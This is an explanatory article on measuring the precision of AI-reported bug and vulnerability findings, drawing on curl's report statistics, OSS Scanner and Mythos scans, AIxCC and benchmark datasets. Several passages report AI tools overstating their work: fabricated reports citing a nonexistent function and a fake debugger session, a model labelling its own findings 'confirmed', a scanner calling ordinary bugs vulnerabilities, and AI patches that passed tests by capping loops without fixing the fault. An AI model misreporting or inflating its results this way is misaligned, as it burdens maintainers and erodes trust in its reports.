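# Measuring the precision of AI-reported findings in auditing and security work

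## What an AI-reported finding is, and why counts alone say little

In auditing and security work, a finding is a claim that a specific fault exists in a specific place. AI systems now report findings about computer programs, proposed code changes, scientific papers and other AI models faster than people can check them. Precision is the share of reported findings that are correct, under a stated definition of "correct". Anyone choosing between two such systems or dealing with their output needs to know that share, which can't be determined from the number of findings alone.

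A typical AI bug finder is a language model with access to a program's source code and to tools for searching and running it. Older analysis software usually has to build a program before examining it, so it misses code meant for other machines or configurations. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, founder and lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, writes that the AI tools read all the source without a build, take account of the third-party libraries the program uses, and compare the comments with the code. One finding in curl was a comment that called a function argument optional, although the function would crash without it. The developers corrected the comment.

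An AI auditor does this kind of work on a whole code base or a whole paper and delivers a list of findings. An AI red-teamer tries to break into a system or, if the target is another AI model, sends requests designed to bring out behaviour the developer wanted to exclude. Both report a place, an alleged fault and some evidence, which together are only a candidate finding until somebody has checked them.

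### One finding, from candidate to fix

curl is about 180,000 lines of code in the language C, and it runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, perhaps thirty billion installations in all. On 15 September 2026 its security team received a report from Luna Tong at Anthropic, who had used OSS Scanner, the company's service for scanning open-source projects (presumably with its own models). Stenberg told the story in *A UAF turned RCE* (2026).

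The candidate was a "use-after-free", meaning that curl kept a pointer to memory it had already released and later used that pointer. To trigger the fault, a malicious server pauses an upload, sends part of a response and then resets the transfer. curl shuts the transfer down but leaves the stale pointer behind. During the clean-up, data from the server can be written to the memory the pointer refers to, and curl may then run code chosen by the attacker. The report came with a proof of concept, an input or test that triggers a claimed fault when run, packaged so that the team could try it themselves.

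The team then began triage, which involves checking a finding, removing duplicates and deciding how serious it is. They confirmed the fault within hours. They rated its severity as high but not critical, because a successful attack needs an upload of roughly the right size to a malicious server and a sequence of memory allocations that differs between Linux distributions. An attempt would most likely cause a crash. The maintainers, who decide what gets fixed in a project, then cut the release cycle from eight weeks to six and released the fix on 14 October. The fault is now listed as CVE-2026-92392, where a CVE is a public identifier for a known vulnerability.

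Stenberg explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that the curl team dismisses most reports quickly, moves some to the public list of ordinary bugs, and accepts a small fraction as vulnerabilities.

### Bugs and vulnerabilities

A bug is any fault that makes a program behave differently from what its developers intended. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm. Deciding which bugs are vulnerabilities depends partly on judgement. Curl's disclosure policy lists faults that it normally doesn't count as vulnerabilities, including small memory leaks, transfers that never end, and most crashes that a malicious server could cause. The reasoning is that a malicious server can stall or overwhelm a program even without these bugs, so applications have to cope with such trouble anyway.

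Whether a finding is correct can depend on how "correct" is defined. A researcher found that curl's check of a website's certificate, which proves the site's identity, wrongly accepted certain names beginning with a dot. The developers fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to issue a CVE, because the internet's naming system doesn't allow such names and an attacker would more or less need a foothold on the victim's machine already. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes, and MITRE sided with curl in June 2026 (Stenberg, *a CVE dispute*, 2026). The finding was correct if "correct" means "a real bug", but if it means "a vulnerability", the finding was a false positive, which is a reported finding that is not correct under the stated definition.

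### Why rare faults make for low precision

Recall is the share of all existing faults that a system reported. It is quite possible for a system to have excellent recall and terrible precision. Suppose that it examines 100,000 functions, of which 100 contain a fault, and that it reports 90% of the faulty functions and 1% of the sound ones:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported | 90 (true positives) | 999 (false positives) | 1,089 |
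| Not reported | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. Precision is low even though the false alarm rate is only 1%, because that rate applies to the sound functions, which outnumber the faulty ones by nearly a thousand to one.

The general formula takes only a few lines. Let π be the base rate, the share of examined places that contain a fault. Let s be the detection rate, the share of faulty places that the system reports, and f the false alarm rate, the share of sound places that it reports anyway. Out of N places, πN are faulty, and the system reports sπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are sound, and it reports f(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the correct findings by all findings cancels N:

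precision = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

In the example above, π = 0.1%, s = 90% and f = 1%. Better detection barely helps in this case, since raising s to 100% increases precision only to 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate f to 0.1% increases it to 47%. For more than half of the findings to be right, f must be below about 0.09%.

Changing the base rate affects precision just as much, so published figures can mislead. If half the functions in the test set are faulty, the same system, with the same s and f, has a precision of 99%. Somebody who reads that figure and then runs the system on ordinary code will get eleven wrong findings for each right one.

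(In practice the inputs are softer than the formula. Nobody knows π for a real code base, its value depends on whether a "place" is a line, a function or a file, and s and f won't be the same for easy and hard faults.)

The base rate also falls as people fix bugs. By May 2026, AI tools had prompted between two and three hundred bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. A scan with Mythos, an Anthropic model with a reputation for finding security flaws, then listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one as a vulnerability, as Stenberg reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Three of the others described behaviour that the documentation already covered, and one was an ordinary bug. A month later, a security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, reported 22 issues after a week's work. Stenberg again counted one confirmed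 vulnerability in his newsletter of 12 June 2026. These results fit a falling base rate, but with samples this small they could easily have another cause.

### What outsiders sent to curl

The curl project has received vulnerability reports from the public for years and has published enough figures about them to show what happened as AI came into use. The reports come from many people using many tools, so the figures don't measure the precision of any one system.

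The curl project ran a bug bounty from April 2019, paying for valid reports. *curl bug-bounty stats* (Stenberg, 2024) gives the totals up to October 2024. The team confirmed 73 of the 477 reports as vulnerabilities, about 15%. Another 92 were real bugs without security consequences, 311 were neither, and one was still open.

The confirmed share of reports to curl fell sharply in 2025. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) stated that by early July only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, and about 20% were "AI slop". *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg, described a May 2025 report of an attack on HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. The report included a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a program for inspecting other programs as they run, but the function it identified as vulnerable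 did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg estimated in the talk that one report in six used to describe a real security flaw, and that the figure had dropped to one in 20 or 30.

The first report in which AI seemed to have accurately spotted a vulnerability in curl came in August of the same year. It was from Big Sleep, a Google team that uses an AI agent to search for unknown flaws. So even at the low point, a maintainer could learn little from the poor average about what a careful user of these tools could do.

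The project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026 and moved vulnerability reporting from HackerOne, a platform for handling such reports, to the code-hosting site GitHub. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, according to *curl security moves again* (2026). In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), published in April, Stenberg wrote that since the return, reports had arrived at about twice the 2025 rate and the share confirmed as vulnerabilities was back at 15–16%. The evidence that ending the bounty caused these changes is weak. In early February, after the bounty had ended, Stenberg thought its removal might not make much difference. AI tools were also improving over the same months, and nobody ran a comparison that would separate the two causes.

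Measured by confirmed vulnerabilities alone, 2026 looks like 2024. What changed was the rest of the pile. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) Stenberg put the average share of reports that were "just a bug" at about 43% for the earlier part of 2026, against 19% in the bounty years. Adding the vulnerabilities, something like 58% of reports now pointed to a real fault of some kind, where the old figure was 35%. (The two 2026 shares come from posts seven months apart, so the sum is rough.)

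Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that fabricated reports were "practically gone" by October 2026. He said the AI tools were still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, but that human reporters were too.

This is progress, but it doesn't make checking any easier. Stenberg noticed in 2024 that the team could reject a hopeless report in minutes, while a long one that looked good took far more work to debunk. According to his newsletter of 27 December, nine reports arrived in the last week of 2025 and one was confirmed. Some of the others took a long time to refute, and one report ran to 736 lines. In his slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he put the work at hours to days per issue, with better reports taking longer.

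The latest figures are less complete. Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026 put the rate in the second half of October at about ten reports a day. The project responded by handling all low- and medium-severity reports in public from 26 October, a change Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). A company scan in November produced 45 findings, of which 11% were confirmed, below the year's average. In the week to 21 November, the team received eight new reports and confirmed none. On 5 December the project had 19 CVEs waiting for its next release, and Stenberg remarked that reports had become harder to count now that most went straight to GitHub. There is no reliable confirmed rate for the end of the year, and one week without a confirmed vulnerability is too little evidence of a trend.

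### Precision or discoveries?

The published rates allow rough monthly estimates. The estimate for April 2026 starts from Stenberg's figure of one report every 20 hours.

| Period | Reports a month | Confirmed share | Confirmed a month | Not confirmed a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2019 to October 2024 | 7 | 15% | 1 | 6 |
| First half of 2025 | 9 | 5% | under 1 | 8 |
| April 2026 | 37 | 15–16% | 6 | 31 |

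The top and bottom rows have the same precision when only vulnerabilities count as correct. They differ about sixfold both in the number of discoveries and in the number of reports that someone had to examine and found not to be vulnerabilities.

A benchmark, a standard test on which developers compare their systems, could reward validated precision, the number of discoveries, or some combination of the two. The argument for rewarding discoveries is that each confirmed vulnerability was in software that billions of devices run, and an attacker with the same tools could have found it first. A score based on precision alone would treat the top and bottom rows as equal. It would also give full marks to a system that reported only one obvious fault.

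The argument for precision starts with the last column. A system can raise its number of discoveries by reporting more, but other people have to sort the results. A score that counts unvalidated findings may reward invented ones, and would have counted the fake HTTP/3 report. Validation solves that problem, but someone still has to do it, and the workload eventually affects discovery too. After four months of what Stenberg described as huge pressure, the curl project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 except from customers with support contracts. Outsiders had to wait until August to report anything they found that month, including real vulnerabilities.

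## Deciding what counts as a correct finding

Before evaluators can validate a finding, they need a rule for what makes it valid. The rule has to define what counts as one finding (a crash, a cause or a report) and how to treat duplicates, known faults, and real bugs that have no effect on security or lie outside what the project promises to protect. It also has to specify whose verdict counts. Evaluators who leave these choices until the results are in can get very different precision figures from the same list of findings.

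### Forty-five findings in curl

In late October 2026, Max Dymond, a curl maintainer, enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, the Anthropic service that produced September's use-after-free report. According to the service's information page, *OSS Scanner*, enrolled projects receive reports from Anthropic's models without human review.

The first results came on 5 November, in an automated email announcing 45 security vulnerabilities. OSS Scanner rated one as medium severity and the other 44 as low. Each had a report and a proof of concept, and many had a suggested fix. Stenberg filed each one as a public GitHub issue, spreading them over several days to avoid overloading the team, and the maintainers gave every issue an initial verdict.

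They confirmed five as low-severity vulnerabilities and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining finding was completely wrong, because curl's code was correct and the suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about.

vulnerability-level precision = 5 / 45 = 11%

bug-level precision = (5 + 36) / 45 = 91%

The argument for the lower figure is that it judges the tool by what it claimed to find. The email reported the findings as vulnerabilities, and that label creates a lot of work. Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, pointed out that every CVE for curl makes security teams all over the world check and update their software, work that the curl project never sees. By this standard, 40 of the 45 findings were false alarms.

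The higher figure suits a project that mainly wants better code. The curl developers fix every bug they know of, and 41 of the findings gave them something to fix (eleven were still unfixed on 18 November). Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. But bug-level precision, here about nine in ten, can make a tool look more useful than it is. No user had ever run into most of these bugs, and Stenberg thought it reasonable to reconsider curl's participation if the findings stayed this trivial.

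The email also listed 23 findings that OSS Scanner itself presented as ordinary bugs, which the maintainers had not yet analysed. A measure of how often any reported finding is correct should include these, which makes the denominator 68. Bug-level precision is then between 60% (if none of the 23 is real) and 94% (if they all are).

### The threshold moved

curl had become stricter not long before the scan. In October Stenberg described a trend of AI models coming up with "crazy sequences or option combinations" that make curl do something unexpected. Some of these are combinations that nobody is likely to use. Others go wrong every time, so the developer of an application would notice at once. Publishing a CVE for such a case protects no users, he argued, and makes work for everyone. The team had discussed dismissing all low-severity reports, but a reporter can appeal, and then somebody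 else will issue the CVE. So the team kept the low category and made it harder to get into.

Nobody has published how many of the 36 ordinary bugs would have counted as low-severity vulnerabilities under the older practice. If two of them had, OSS Scanner's confirmed share would have been 7 out of 45, or 16%, in line with the 15–16% for all reports to curl in April. The stricter threshold could therefore explain the whole shortfall.

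Bug-level precision is much less sensitive to this, because a finding that drops out of the low category becomes an ordinary bug and stays in the numerator.

Keeping a dated copy of the project's rules helps only partly. curl's policy defines low severity as a security problem that is "truly hard or unlikely to exploit or trigger", which leaves a lot to judgment, and the team often checks how it judged recent cases. Individual verdicts can also change, since the team will reassess an issue if someone objects with a convincing argument (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*). Anyone comparing two tools at the vulnerability level should have the same people judge both sets of findings, mixed together, in the same period, and set a date after which verdicts no longer change.

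### Five findings under the heading "confirmed"

In May 2026, Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, but only the model itself had confirmed them. According to a note in the scan report, subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the task) read the files, and the main session then checked each candidate against the source code before recording it. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) found the word "confirmed" a little amusing. His team spent some hours reducing the list to one vulnerability, which it rated low severity.

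| | Mythos, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Vulnerability-level precision | 20% | 11% |
| Bug-level precision | 40% | 91% |

Mythos is ahead under one definition and far behind under the other. Neither ranking is very reliable, because changing a single verdict would move either Mythos figure by 20 percentage points and curl raised its threshold between the two scans.

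Precision here also depends on which findings are counted. The Mythos report also described about twenty bugs that it didn't present as vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw barely any false positives among them, though the team was still investigating when he wrote. If all twenty were real, bug-level precision for the whole report was about 22 out of 25, or 88%.

The documentation for curl's API (the set of functions that other programs call) ruled out three of the Mythos findings. Under curl's policy, a problem probably isn't a vulnerability if it arises only when an application uses the API in a way that the documentation doesn't support, although the team accepts that people can argue about what the documentation means. So even bug-level precision depends partly on the documentation and how people interpret it. The same behaviour can be a bug in a project with thin documentation and a known limitation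 in one with thorough documentation.

### Real bugs that a project excludes

A threat model is a project's account of the attackers and uses it commits to withstanding. curl's disclosure policy serves as its threat model, mostly by listing exclusions. curl normally excludes API misuse, attacks by someone who already has access to the local machine, and bugs in test code or in experimental features that are off by default.

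Curl's definition of a vulnerability also excludes faults in code that hasn't been part of a release, which an evaluator can easily overlook. The Mythos scan ran on curl's development branch. A dangerous fault that exists only on that branch doesn't count as a vulnerability under curl's rules, even though finding it is useful and the best time to find it is probably before release.

A report closed as "won't fix" may still describe a real bug, because the label only records that the maintainers won't act on it. curl, for example, closes low- and medium-severity reports without action if the fault exists only in releases more than three years old, because the team has no time for them. The evaluator should therefore check why the report was closed. If the maintainers agree that the program misbehaves but won't spend time on it, the finding is correct at the bug level. If they say the program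 is meant to behave that way, the finding is a false positive at both levels.

The reverse mistake is to treat a fix as proof of a vulnerability. The curl developers fixed the certificate bug involving a leading dot but refused to assign it a CVE.

### Who decides

Accepting the tool's own classification of its findings costs almost nothing, but the Mythos list shows that it can differ greatly from the maintainers'. Many companies will want to pay outside reviewers instead. Anthropic does this in its wider scanning programme. Security firms triage the candidates, and the company's overall true positive rate is based on their reviews (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Even paid reviewers are in short supply. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed about 6,000.

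An outside reviewer can run a proof of concept to see whether the program crashes, but will find it harder to know what the program is supposed to do. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security-data company VulnCheck, lists questions that maintainers can answer, such as whether an attacker can reach the faulty component and whether the fault lies outside the project's security boundary.

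Maintainers aren't neutral, however. Each vulnerability they confirm requires an advisory and a CVE, and in October Stenberg wrote that he aimed to "deny and decline more vulnerabilities harder". Workload wasn't his only argument for this, but an overloaded team has a reason to find such arguments persuasive. The people who report faults lean the other way, and Stenberg considered it basically unheard of for a researcher to understate a problem.

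An appeal is a weak check on reporters or maintainers. When the reporter of the leading-dot bug appealed to MITRE, it asked curl for its reasoning three times between February and June, and Stenberg gave much the same answer each time. This process is too slow for most evaluations. It is more practical to accept the maintainers' verdict by default and send disputed findings to reviewers who don't know which tool produced them.

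Published status labels are a poor substitute for judging whether a finding is correct. Anthropic's dashboard counts a bug as "acknowledged by maintainer" once the maintainers have responded to the report, which, read literally, includes rejections. "Patched upstream" is better evidence, because somebody thought the code worth changing, but at curl that label would cover the 36 ordinary bugs as well as the five vulnerabilities.

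### Crashes, causes and duplicates

So far, each report has counted as one finding. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, shows how this can go wrong. In its August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched open-source programs for faults without human help. The organisers had planted most of the faults. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the results and the systems' code.

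One system broke down early and left more than 1,200 inputs that all triggered the same vulnerability. Suppose it had also reported nine faults that didn't exist. Its precision would be about 99% (1,200 out of 1,209) if findings were counted by input, but 10% (1 out of 10) if they were counted by root cause, the mistake a developer has to correct.

Root causes are the better unit, but identifying them takes work. Automatic deduplication compares crash traces and can merge separate faults. In the network program shadowsocks-libev, the organisers counted five heap buffer overflows, where a program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory. All five were in the function json_parse_ex and differed only in their line numbers. Systems that grouped crashes by function, or by general similarity, failed to tell them apart. The same happened with faults that made the PDF library pdfbox time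 out, because their traces were nearly identical.

The five overflows are arguably one fault, since they were the same mistake repeated in different places, and a maintainer might well prefer one report to five. Zhang and colleagues found that some systems recognised the pattern and wrote a patch that fixed every instance, including ones for which they had no crashing input.

The unit used to count findings has a large effect on precision. Suppose a system correctly reports all five overflows in one function, each on a different line, along with five false findings in five other functions. If each line is counted separately, precision is 5 out of 10, or 50%. If each function is counted once, it is 1 out of 6, or 17%.

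Part of that drop is an artefact of the merging rule. False findings have no real root cause, so a rule that merges findings only when they share one reduces the number of correct findings but not the number of false ones. The evaluator has to group false findings too, by their alleged cause and location. If all five false findings were about the same supposedly missing check in one function, they would count as one, and precision would return to 50%.

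A workable test is to count two faults as one if correcting one place in the code would remove both. This probably keeps the five overflows separate, as the organisers did, and it merges the 1,200 crashing inputs. The test requires a proper correction, though. When Zhang and colleagues had two AI agents write patches, experts found errors in 26 of 57 patches from MultiRetrieval, a minimal patching agent taken from one team's system, and in 20 of 53 from Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. All of these patches had passed the automatic tests. A common error was to put a fixed limit on how many times a loop could run, without correcting whatever made it run forever. Such a limit could stop several unrelated timeouts and make them look like one fault.

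### Faults that somebody already knew about

Duplicates also arise when different reporters submit the same finding. In his October slides, Stenberg linked these to several people running the same tools on the same code. Delay has a similar effect. Garrity found 18 findings in Anthropic's public ledger that the projects had patched before Anthropic reported them.

A tool can correctly report a bug that someone else has already reported, in which case the maintainers gain nothing. It seems wrong to call such a finding a false positive, since the tool would then lose precision only because of the timing. AIxCC similarly did not treat correct duplicates as errors. But the finding isn't a new discovery either, so the simplest solution is to mark it as correct and keep a separate count of new findings.

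### A definition to adopt

An evaluator could use the following wording, after filling in the version and the dates and before running any tool.

1. A finding is one alleged fault at one place in a stated version of the program. Two findings are the same if properly correcting one place in the code would remove both. Assessors group wrong findings by the place and cause they allege. Each group counts once, and the evaluator publishes the number of duplicates.
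2. A finding is correct at the bug level if that version behaves as the finding describes, and if this behaviour conflicts with the documentation for that version or with what the maintainers intended. A maintainer's decision not to fix a fault does not make the finding wrong.
3. A finding is correct at the vulnerability level if it is correct at the bug level and an attacker could use the fault to do harm that the project's security policy, as it stood on the stated date, covers. If the project has no such policy, the evaluator writes one in advance.
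4. A finding that repeats something the project already knew, or had fixed in a later version, can be correct but is not new.
5. The maintainers decide. If they don't answer by the stated date, or if either side disputes the verdict, two reviewers who don't know which tool produced the finding apply the same rules. If the reviewers disagree, the finding is unresolved.
6. The evaluator publishes precision at both levels, with the counts, for everything the tool delivered and separately for the findings it presented as vulnerabilities. Where findings remain unresolved, the evaluator gives each figure twice, once with all of them right and once with all of them wrong.

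## Building a test set with known answers

Maintainers take time to reach a verdict, and they rarely judge two tools on the same code. Evaluators therefore often compare tools by running them on code with known faults. They mark each finding right or wrong against the list of those faults, which is called the ground truth, or answer key.

A list of real faults is enough to measure recall, but measuring precision also requires verified negatives, which are places that somebody has examined and found to be sound. Without them, an evaluator can't tell a wrong finding from a right one that is missing from the list. Verified negatives are harder to get than confirmed faults, which a crash can prove, because no ordinary test can prove that a fault is absent. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, pointed out that a "non-vulnerable" label usually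 means only that nobody has labelled the code vulnerable.

### Where the answers come from

Planted faults give the evaluator the most control, because whoever inserts a fault knows where it is and what triggers it. This makes them good for measuring recall on one type of fault at a time. The OWASP Benchmark, a standard suite for testing scanners, has 2,740 short Java programs, 1,415 with a planted vulnerability and 1,325 that are safe. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a safe program that stores a visitor's input under one key of a lookup table and a harmless constant under another, then puts the constant into a system command. CodeQL and Semgrep, two rule-based scanners, both warn that an attacker could inject a command, because they don't track which key the value came from.

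The labels in such a suite are reliable, but the programs are much simpler than real ones. *OpenAnt* (2026) cites research in which detection accuracy averaged 10.5% higher on synthetic code than on real code. The organisers of AIxCC avoided this problem by planting faults in real programs. But real programs also contain faults that nobody planted, and a tool that reports one will seem wrong unless somebody checks.

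Evaluators can use historical CVEs to test a tool on faults that developers really made. The evaluator runs the tool on the version before the fix and labels the code that the fix changed as the location of the fault. The label is wrong if the fix also changed sound code, and the rest of the program remains unlabeled. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java*, ran CodeQL on 167 old versions of Java projects and counted an alert as correct only if it involved the methods behind the listed CVE. By this rule, the ten noisiest queries produced 19,456 "false positives". The researchers then reviewed 500 sampled code paths and locations by hand. In 37% of them, the program checked or constrained the value before using it, and in 29%, attackers couldn't reach the code, for instance because it was in tests. Another 28%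 depended on whom the project trusts, such as its own administrators. An evaluator whose threat model includes malicious administrators would count some of this last group as correct.

Deliberately vulnerable teaching applications, which let students practise breaking in, contain many faults in little code. They take little effort to label and cover many types of fault. But the faults are often textbook cases and are far more common than in ordinary software, and a model may have memorised the published solutions.

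Testing a tool against past expert audits measures whether it would have caught what mattered to one organisation. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) built a test set at Airbnb from bug bounty reports, outside penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and engineers' own reports. They kept only cases where a language model could detect the vulnerability in the code just before the fix but not just after it, which left 49. The labels in such a test set reflect what people tended to look for. At Airbnb, missing or faulty permission checks were heavily over-represented, so the researchers had to rebalance the sample.

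Experts can also label fresh code. Models can't have memorised the answers, and the experts can rule on sound code as well as faulty code. But the work is slow, and experts can disagree. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024), two security researchers spent more than 150 hours on 300 functions and agreed on 82% of them before discussion. Outsiders also need access to the labels to check the results. The security company Semgrep had its own researchers set the answers for a group of open-source projects. Its post *3.5x more true positives* (2026) reports precision of 64–71% for four AI set-ups, with recall from 9% to 44%. The set-up with the highest recall was Semgrep's own product, and the post doesn't name the projects or the faults.

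### How older datasets got their labels wrong

Researchers who trained vulnerability detectors needed hundreds of thousands of labelled functions, far too many to read. Most of them labelled the old version of a function vulnerable if a security fix had changed it. This mislabels functions that changed only to accommodate a fix elsewhere. For example, fixing a buffer overflow may mean passing the buffer's size to a function, which changes every place that calls it, so all the callers get the label too. Risse and colleagues traced 38–66% of the wrong labels, depending on the dataset, to knock-on changes of this kind. In the Devign dataset, more than half of the wrong labels came from commits (recorded code changes) that had been selected by keyword and weren't security fixes.

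Several teams checked samples of the functions that three popular datasets labelled vulnerable. Croft and Risse did this, as did two papers that introduced newer datasets: *DiverseVul* (2023) and *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced PrimeVul. The table gives the share of labels the teams judged correct.

| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | *DiverseVul* | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
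| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BigVul | 54% | 25% | – | 39% |
| Devign | 80% | – | 24% | 47% |
| DiverseVul | – | 60% | – | 65% |

The samples were small, but much of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of a correct label. According to Risse and colleagues, Croft's team could accept a "vulnerable" label on a function that merely called a vulnerable one. *DiverseVul* rejected the label if the fault wasn't recognisable from the labelled function alone.

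Duplicates were another problem. Croft and colleagues found that 17–99% of the entries in some datasets were duplicates, so the same function could appear in both the training and test data. Removing the duplicates reduced measured performance by up to 82%.

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul with stricter rules, labelling a function vulnerable only if it was the sole function that the fix changed or if the public description of the CVE pointed to it. By their own check, the first rule gave correct labels 86% of the time and the second 92%. StarCoder2, a code model trained on BigVul, had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 68% on BigVul and 3% on PrimeVul. Bad labels explain only part of that drop. Training on PrimeVul raised the score to 18%, and vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul, which by itself lowers precision.

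Other replacements use language models or program execution. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) describes CleanVul, a dataset built by having a model rate from 0 to 4 how likely each change was to be a vulnerability fix. The most convincing labels come from running the program and watching the fault occur.

### Pairing vulnerable code with its fixed version

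The fixed version of vulnerable code can also serve as a negative example. The evaluator shows the tool the vulnerable and fixed versions separately, and gives credit only if it flags the first and clears the second. Ding and colleagues used pairs that shared at least 80% of their text, so that a tool couldn't succeed just by flagging code that looks risky.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested seven large models in this way on six sets of pairs. The models got only 6–25% of pairs right. On a set of 1,000 pairs, GPT-5.2 was right on 111, flagged both versions in 819, cleared both in 51 and got 19 the wrong way round. It therefore flagged 111 + 819 = 930 vulnerable functions and 819 + 19 = 838 fixed ones:

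precision = 930 / (930 + 838) = 53%

Flagging everything would have given 50%. Yet GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 score of the seven on this set, because it missed so little.

The share of correct pairs can also mislead. A model that ignores the code and flags each function with probability p gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is 25% at p = 0.5, and reverses a pair with the same probability. Subtracting the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct pairs corrects for such guessing. GPT-5.2 then scores 9%, and Grok 4.3, the best of the seven models on this set, scores 22%.

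These results are for single functions without the surrounding program, which is much harder than auditing a repository. All 151 functions that Risse and colleagues confirmed as vulnerable needed outside context, such as what values the callers could pass in. Missing context doesn't fully explain the results, though. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of smaller models, and it ranked the vulnerable version above the fixed one in 78% of pairs with matched lengths. The function text evidently contained some usable information that the models' answers didn't reflect.

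The fixed version is a verified negative only for the fault that was patched. If a tool flags it for a different fault, the finding may be right. Scorers therefore need to compare the alleged cause as well as the location. *ChainVul* (2026) gives an example of a report that names the right type of error, the use of a null pointer, but for a different variable from the one the patch protects.

Fixes can also be incomplete. Cichoń and Dmitruk's collection includes 1,541 pairs based on vulnerabilities that someone reproduced by running the program. Reproduction is better evidence than a commit message, at least for the vulnerable version in each pair.

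### RealVuln and its traps

For *RealVuln*, Pellew and Raza (2026) labelled 26 deliberately vulnerable Python repositories by hand. The answer key has 796 entries: 676 vulnerabilities and 120 traps, which are pieces of code that look vulnerable but are safe. One trap is a login function that passes a visitor's input to a database query. It resembles SQL injection, where an attacker's input becomes part of a database command, but the library it uses keeps the input separate from the command.

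A finding matches an entry if it names the same file, an acceptable fault type and a line within ten lines of the labelled code. The ten-line margin is generous because the repositories total about 20,000 lines and have, on average, one vulnerability every 30 lines. A misplaced finding of the right type could therefore match by chance.

Pellew and Raza ran 15 scanners. Grok 4.20 Reasoning had the highest precision, 93%, but its recall was 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 79% precision and 50% recall. Kolega.Dev, which Pellew and Raza develop, had 39% precision and 81% recall, and it came first on their headline score, which favours recall. Semgrep's rule-based scanner had about 20% precision. None of these figures predicts precision on ordinary code, where faults are much rarer.

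The traps affect precision less than one might expect, because Pellew and Raza count every finding that matches nothing in the key as false, whether or not it concerns a trap. The traps do provide evidence that some of these findings really are false. Kolega.Dev's recall implies about 547 correct findings, and its precision then implies about 863 false ones. At most 120 of those can be about traps. Counting the other 740 or so as false assumes that the key lists every vulnerability.

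### Real bugs that are missing from the key

That assumption is risky even for small programs. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri avoided it by measuring only recall. In one of their cases, the AI reviewer missed the known vulnerability, a leak of private messages, but reported eight missing permission checks in related parts of the same service. All eight could be genuine, but treating the answer key as complete would have counted them as false positives.

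*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) has enough detail for a worked example. The researchers work for Snyk, a security company, and their answer key is the output of Snyk's own scanner on ten small JavaScript applications. They ran each AI configuration five times and counted how many distinct findings matched the key and how many didn't.

Two of the unmatched findings, both reports of SQL injection, appeared in every run of every model. One was false, because the application built a suspicious database command but the function that received it only printed the text and returned an empty list. The other, which Snyk's scanner had missed, was probably real because the code pasted an ID straight into a command that deletes records.

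The table shows what happens to precision if an evaluator accepts those two verdicts and leaves the other unmatched findings open. (Tal and colleagues' own precision figures, 91.5% and 62.6%, don't count distinct findings in this way.)

| | Claude Opus 4.6 Medium | Claude Sonnet 4.6 Medium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched the key | 25 | 36 |
| Did not match | 5 | 60 |
| Precision if all unmatched findings are false | 25/30 = 83% | 36/96 = 38% |
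| Precision after adding the probable SQL injection | 26/30 = 87% | 37/96 = 39% |
| Precision if all the open findings are also real | 29/30 = 97% | 95/96 = 99% |

Changing the verdict on one finding moves the Opus figure by three points. For Sonnet, the answer key alone can't distinguish a poor tool from an excellent one. Many of Sonnet's 60 extra findings may have been wrong, since 37 of them appeared in only one of the five runs. But a finding that appears only once can still be correct, so someone has to read them.

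The matched findings need checking too. Tal and colleagues counted a finding as a match if it named the right type of fault, even in a different file, so some of the 25 and 36 matches may have described the wrong fault.

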